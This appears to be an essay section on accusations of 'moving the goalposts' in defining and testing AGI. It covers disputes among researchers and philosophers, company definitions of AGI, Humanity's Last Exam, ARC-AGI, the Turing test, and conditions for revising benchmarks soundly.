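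Philosophers commenting at Daily Nous argued that Chen and colleagues changed the standard within their own article. Daniel Story noted that they define AGI by comparing machines with what people can do. When critics object that some human cognitive tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues answer that this demand reflects an anthropocentric bias. But such a definition is already anthropocentric, so they can't reject one part of the comparison on that ground. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that they shift from general intelligence to AGI.

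Critics say that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled, but under Chollet's definition the one who learned faster is more intelligent. The reply therefore supports, at most, the claim that models have AGI in the sense of broad skill.

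### The charge against developers

Marcus answered Legg in 2023 by asking whose goalposts had moved. About 18 months earlier, he had proposed defining AGI as flexible, general intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's, and Legg had not objected. In his view, beating a typical person was a much lower standard, like lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He argued that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better at sums than the average person.

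The point about reliability is fair, since a system could beat typical people on average and still make mistakes that no sensible person would. But Marcus restates Legg's standard as "better than the average untrained human on many tasks", when Legg had written "virtually all". The calculator comparison also sets a higher standard than Marcus's own definition, because people are unreliable at long sums. His tests have changed too, though his definition has not. In 2022 he and Ernest Davis offered Elon Musk a bet whose tasks included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The later bet with Brundage left out physical tasks and added Nobel-worthy discoveries. This suggests that a loose definition allows the standard to change without anyone rewriting the definition or acting in bad faith.

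In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus lists other ways developers and their allies have shifted the standard. Some define AGI in economic terms, so that a set of narrow programs, one for each job, would count as AGI. Others fit the definition to existing systems, and he criticizes the 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig for this. He says Sam Altman writes about the consequences of AGI without defining it.

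OpenAI's economic definition of AGI appears in its 2018 Charter. Marcus's chronology is therefore doubtful where he treats that definition as a retreat from a February 2023 statement, which described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI had been using two standards at once. That may be worse than replacing one with the other, because the company could appeal to whichever suited it.

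Other companies have their own definitions. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, report that Google refers to "most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft has described AGI as matching people at all tasks. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI", which he would consider achieved when AI agents could be hired for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Fletcher and Khan call such definitions political instruments because they steer attention towards abilities that suit the company's business.

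### Four different changes

People use "moving the goalposts" for at least four things:

| Change | Example | Effect on the earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a worn-out test of the same property | SuperGLUE succeeded GLUE as a test of language understanding | It still counts, but no longer separates the best systems |
| Raising the pass mark | Many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman ability | A system that used to qualify no longer does |
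| Lowering the pass mark | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted breadth without requiring a minimum level of skill | A system that used to fall short now qualifies |
| Changing the property | Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to potential profits | It becomes irrelevant |

Replacing the test is the only change that keeps the meaning of AGI the same. The other changes can be reasonable, but anyone who makes one is answering a new question and should say so.

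A replacement can be hard to tell from a raised pass mark, because new tests are nearly always harder for machines. One check is to give both tests to the same people. If only the machines' scores fall, the new test has exposed a weakness in them, but if people's scores fall too, the pass mark has gone up. The human baseline was 87.1 on GLUE and 89.8 on SuperGLUE, so SuperGLUE looks like a replacement.

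### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. By then, leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, so it could no longer show which was best. Nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries contributed questions to the new exam, encouraged by $500,000 in prizes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Others require translating or analysing ancient texts, or solving graduate-level mathematics problems.

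Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and the organisers accepted it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that went on to human reviewers, who helped reduce them to a public set of 2,500 and a private held-out set. The first scores were therefore bound to be low. GPT-4o got 2.7%, and OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%, the best result on the full set.

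Choosing questions this way also makes later models look more improved than they are. Suppose two models can each answer 50 of 100 questions, with 35 in common. If the test maker keeps only the 50 questions that the first model missed, the first model will score zero, while the second, which knows just as much, will get 15 right, or 30%. This effect may account for some of the early improvement on the exam, but it can hardly explain the later gains. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, Google's Gemini Deep Think was approaching but had not reached 50% in early 2026. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% with tools in its launch announcement for Claude Fable 5.2. The models in the original test had reasoned and answered without tools, so the tools may account for part of the difference.

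By October the makers had also issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The independent tester Artificial Analysis reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68% on it. The errors that FutureHouse had found in the exam's chemistry and biology answers were a good reason to revise it. Correcting a wrong answer key does not raise the standard for passing, and if anything it helps the models, because they no longer lose points for correct answers.

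Judged by how people would score, replacing MMLU with Humanity's Last Exam raised the pass mark. An educated adult who did reasonably well on MMLU would fail almost every question on the exam outside their own field. This would have been a fault if the makers had presented the exam as a test for AGI, but they did not. When the best score was still 8%, Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would show that a system could match experts on the latest science and on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that it could do research autonomously or was an AGI. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

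*Humanity's Last Exam* gave a contact address beginning with "agibenchmark", which suggested a test for AGI, and its abstract called the exam "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version that Nature published a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), no longer called it final. A Live Science headline said that acing the exam might point to the first signs of AGI, but the article reported that the exam's makers denied this.

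Low scores misled people too. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) used the models' difficulties to introduce an argument that they "don't really learn" and that there is nothing beneath their language. The exam could not support that argument, because nearly all humans would fail it as well. Neither a score of 8% nor one of 74.2% is much evidence of whether a system has the general ability of an educated adult.

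### Why it can be right to replace a test

A single system that passes a test but plainly lacks general ability refutes the claim that any system able to pass that test is generally intelligent. Deep Blue did this for chess in 1997. The mistake was to make that claim, and anyone who kept using chess as a criterion afterwards would have been repeating it.

In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that only looked up replies in the table could pass any typed test, but Maudlin says nobody would call it intelligent. The table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but he considers this irrelevant, because if an unintelligent system could pass in principle, then passing cannot be what intelligence consists of.

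A more practical defence came from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in a debate about the limits of deep learning that scientists should not expect one permanent benchmark to settle an empirical question. Researchers need more sensitive instruments as they learn more. *ARC Prize 2025* likewise calls adaptation the critical idea in benchmark design. People are also not obliged to call a machine AGI because it met an earlier standard, since a promise about a test doesn't change what the machine can do.

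All this depends on the word "plainly". It was easy to show that Deep Blue lacked general ability, because it could do almost nothing except play chess. It is much harder to show this of a model that writes programs, proves theorems and learns unfamiliar games. A sceptic who says that such a model lacks general ability needs evidence other than a machine's passing the test, or the argument assumes its conclusion.

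### When a denial cannot be tested

If someone treats every pass as proof that the test was bad, they can never count any result as evidence of AGI. They may still be right to deny that machines have it, but their denial no longer depends on anything machines do.

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another reply in Nature, comes close to this. Vannacci argues that we have no way to explain human behaviour without appealing to intelligence, whereas token prediction, the known mechanism of a language model, is enough to explain what the model does. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but to establish that a system has it, he would require evidence that its behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". It is hard to see how any engineered system could meet this requirement, since a complete account of how it works would always explain its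 behaviour. As McDermott said when discussing Deep Blue, a complete account of the brain would also explain human behaviour.

Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance, however good, would persuade him that a system was an AGI. He answered that output alone never could, so no benchmark score would be enough. But he would consider other evidence, such as how the system came about and whether it works in a way suitably similar to the way people do.

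*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that AGI is impossible because living things and the rest of nature are "non-ergodic", and computers cannot model non-ergodic systems. Roughly, a system is non-ergodic if no record of its past behaviour, however long, reliably predicts its future behaviour. The paper concedes that flaws in particular benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible, but it predicts that machines will fail continually renewed tests built from non-ergodic data that were not in their training data. Such tests could prove the prediction wrong, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle it because the rules of its games never change.

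gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, borrows a way to tell these cases apart from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who believed that everything circled the Earth kept adding corrections to fit the observed movements of the planets, but the corrections predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory gave it, astronomers also added something, an unseen planet. They calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle pointed his telescope there and found Neptune. Both groups protected their theory from an awkward result, but only the second took a risk in doing so. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who says after a pass that the machine lacks some ability should be able to name a new task at which it will fail.

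### Conditions for a sound revision

These arguments are compatible. One shows that a pass need not settle the matter, and the other that it must be possible for something to. Together they suggest four conditions for changing a test:

1. Before the result is known, say what a pass would and would not show.
2. After a pass, give evidence of the ability that is still missing, preferably a task that ordinary people can do and the system cannot.
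3. Let the old result stand, as evidence of whatever the test did measure.
4. Say what result would count against the new position.

The third condition has a mathematical basis. If failing a test would make AGI less likely, then passing it must make AGI at least slightly more likely, because the probabilities after a pass and after a failure have to average out to the probability before the test. In the invented example near the start of this history, a pass raised the probability of AGI only from 10% to 15% once developers were training for the test. Passing five such tests would raise it to just over 50% if the tests were independent, but someone who discarded each test after the system passed it would still put the probability at 10%. Real tests overlap a good deal, so five exams in the same format may provide little more evidence than one.

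*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) meets the fourth condition more clearly than most proposals. It recommends deriving tests from a theory of the ability being tested, and says that people should reject this method if standard benchmarks predict behaviour in truly new conditions just as well. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), someone asked sceptics what would convince them. One answer was a machine that reliably handled every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction, which is a testable standard but one that no human would meet.

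The conditions apply equally to people who declare that AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set no minimum level of skill, so it is unclear what failure by GPT-4 would have shown them wrong.

#### ARC-AGI after o3

Chollet responded fairly well to o3's result in December 2024. He had warned in 2019 against reading too much into a human-level score, although the benchmark's later name, ARC-AGI, encouraged people to do so. He called o3's result a breakthrough, pointed to easy puzzles that it still failed, and predicted that it would do badly on the next version of the test. Like the prediction of Neptune, his could have turned out wrong, but the released o3 did even worse than he expected, while members of the public succeeded in most of their attempts.

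He also said consistently that he would change his mind if nobody could find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. If ARC-AGI-4's tasks require inventions that most people could not produce, a machine's failure on them will no longer show that such tasks remain. In that case, ARC Prize would be raising the pass mark and should say so.

#### The Turing test after GPT-4.5

The way some sceptics dropped the Turing test is harder to defend. They had treated it as the criterion for machine intelligence and should have admitted they had been wrong. Others, as Maudlin points out, had rejected the test long before any machine passed it, so they have nothing to explain.

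Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the Turing test is easy to game, citing Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot. By the time they wrote, GPT-4.5 had done far better. They respond to the weakest pass and ignore the strongest, so they do not let the old result stand. They could have made a better case from the GPT-4.5 experiment, in which the primitive chatbot ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o.

They also set no thresholds for the abilities they say would count in future, which are reliable performance in new situations, long-term reasoning and persistent goals. They dismissed AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős partly because some of those problems were obscure and not especially deep. The Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's system solved in September, is both well known and deep. A sceptic who thinks this proof doesn't count either should say what kind of proof would.
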